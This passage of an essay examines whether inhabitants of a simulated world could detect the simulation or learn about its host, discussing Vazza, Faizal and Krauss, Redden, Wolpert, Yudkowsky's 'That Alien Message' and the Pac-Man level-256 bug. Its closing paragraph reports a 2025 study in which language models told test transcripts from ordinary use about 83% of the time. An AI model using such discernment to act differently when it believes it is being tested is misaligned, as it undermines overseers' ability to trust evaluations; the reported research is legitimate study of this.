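An earlier supposed disproof relied on such demanding calculations. In 2017 Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin studied quantum systems that a standard method on ordinary computers cannot simulate efficiently, and some newspapers reported that we are not living in a simulation. Aaronson wrote in the title of his blog post *Because you asked* that the hypothesis "has not been falsified; remains unfalsifiable". Bostrom answers that the simulators could use quantum computers.

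The most important limit on Vazza's argument, which he states himself, is that it applies only to a host world that works like ours. He generated a million imaginary universes, varying six constants, such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity, over 40 orders of magnitude. With many combinations of these constants, a universe could simulate the less detailed earth in real time using a modest amount of power. He accepts that we could not test the simulation hypothesis even in theory if the host world had entirely different laws.

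Vazza has a good argument against one scenario, in which people whose universe has our physics simulate the earth down to the scale of neutrinos. The argument cannot show that we are not simulated. We know how much energy it takes to erase a bit only from physics done in this world, and if this world is a simulation, that physics describes the program.

### Would it break the rules of logic?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make a stronger claim. They call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". Their argument goes roughly like this:

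1. A complete theory of physics would consist of a finite list of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. It would be consistent and could express ordinary arithmetic.
2. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any such theory leaves some true statements unprovable.
3. Some of these statements are about the physical world, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. Something beyond any algorithm must therefore make them true.
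5. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it would leave that part of reality out.

The problem arises between steps 3 and 4. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, responds with the example of the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of living and dead cells. Each turn, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. No algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down. Yet any laptop can run the game, because computing the next turn only requires counting each cell's living neighbours.

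Redden argues that a computer can carry out a process even if a theory cannot prove some things about it. Gödel's theorem would rule out a simulation only if some physical process had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found one that does. Faizal and colleagues do cite real results about undecidable questions in physics. For example, no algorithm can decide for every quantum material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next one. But Wolpert (2024) points out in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* that an experiment cannot measure the properties these results concern.

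Faizal and colleagues fill the gap by adding a non-algorithmic source of truth to their theory and supposing that nature contains it. This comes close to assuming their conclusion. Even if they were right, they would have shown only that no computer of the kind we know could run our universe. A host world might contain the same non-algorithmic processes, and its engineers might have built machines that use them.

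Wolpert reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that no experiment can rule out that a computer is producing everything we measure. This follows if a powerful enough computer could calculate the result of any experiment, given enough information about the starting conditions, as many physicists suppose. Wolpert also proves that a universe could contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including itself, though with a delay. These results do not contradict Vazza, because Wolpert lets the computer's memory grow as large as it needs to and does not ask where the energy would come from.

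### A question that every device gets wrong

An older theorem of Wolpert's concerns what anything inside a universe can find out about it. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he considers any device that somebody can set up in various ways and that then answers yes or no, such as a computer, or a telescope together with the astronomer who uses it.

Let u be the complete history of the universe, and let Y(u) be the device's answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be the correct answer to some question about the universe. The device can *infer* Γ only if one of its settings guarantees the right answer, meaning that Y(u) = Γ(u) in every possible history in which the device has that setting.

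Suppose we ask the device, "Will you answer no?" The correct answer is yes when the device answers no, and no when it answers yes, so Γ(u) = −Y(u). To answer correctly, the device would need Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible because Y(u) is either +1 or −1. Every device therefore has at least one question it cannot reliably answer. This holds whatever the laws of physics are and however fast the device is, even if someone programs the right answer into it beforehand.

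The theorem rules out an inhabitant that can answer every question, but Wolpert also shows that for any single question, some possible device could answer it reliably. For example, a second computer might watch what the first one answers. The theorem also applies to people in the host world, and it does not rule out inhabitants learning a particular fact, such as how gravity works outside.

### That Alien Message

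Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message* (2008) encourages the opposite intuition, that a good enough reasoner could learn a great deal about the host world from very little evidence. In its story, stars across the sky change brightness one after another, in a pattern that turns out to be a message. The people are much cleverer than we are and have years to study each part of the message. They eventually work out that their world is a simulation and that the message comes from outside.

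Yudkowsky argues that human scientists waste most of their evidence, though Einstein wasted less than others. According to a summary of *That Alien Message*, a huge team that studied a transmission bit by bit could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. In the essay itself, Yudkowsky writes that an ideal reasoner would be considering general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame of a falling apple.

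A single picture could hold more than enough information to identify the correct theory among many. A colour picture with a million pixels takes up 24 million bits before compression, while choosing one theory from a billion equally likely ones takes only about 30. But the bits are useful only if they depend on which theory is true.

Suppose a camera takes a picture every tenth of a second, and the apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres in the first three. Constant acceleration fits any three distances, including these, so a reasoner would need a fourth frame to test it. The same three pictures could show an apple falling on the moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, if the camera waited about 2.4 times as long between frames. Other details, such as a bent blade of grass, might help decide between these possibilities. An ideal reasoner would also treat simpler theories as more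 probable from the outset. It could plausibly think of general relativity this early, but it would need much more evidence to know the theory was true.

More pictures would not help with two host worlds that produce the same simulation. If H₁ and H₂ are the two possible host worlds and D is everything an inhabitant has observed, then by Bayes's theorem

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

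If the observations are equally likely in both worlds, the first fraction on the right is 1. The observations then don't change the inhabitant's odds, however intelligent it is.

Wolpert gives an extreme example in which simulators run our world using fully homomorphic encryption, a technique that lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. If the simulators lost the key, our whole history would look like random noise to them. Nothing would be different for us, so we could not tell from any observation whether they could read their own simulation.

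The people in Yudkowsky's story are in a much better position because they receive a message whose contents depend on the outer world, so their success doesn't violate the data-processing inequality.

### Quirks of design

Designers can also send a message without meaning to, through the design quirks that Chalmers worried about in sealed worlds. The cubic grid that Beane and colleagues proposed to look for would be one such quirk.

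Vazza writes that conscious creatures inside the arcade game *Pac-Man* might notice that their world is grainy, but would never guess that the world outside has gravity or a third dimension. He is probably right about gravity, but they could learn something about the machine running the game. The original game breaks down at level 256, where half the screen fills with jumbled symbols, because the program stores the level number in eight binary digits, which can only count from 0 to 255. A clever creature that reached this level might guess that its world runs on a machine that counts in binary, eight digits at a time.

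That would still leave many possible machines and even more possible builders. The creature would also have to trust that nobody had planted the fault to mislead it. Quirks are most useful to someone who already knows what different designers tend to do.

Language models can compare a test with ordinary use because they have read a great deal about both. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models how likely various transcripts were to come from tests. When a transcript of a real test was paired with one of ordinary use, the best model gave the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. An inhabitant of a simulation that had never seen anything from an unsimulated world would have no such examples to compare.
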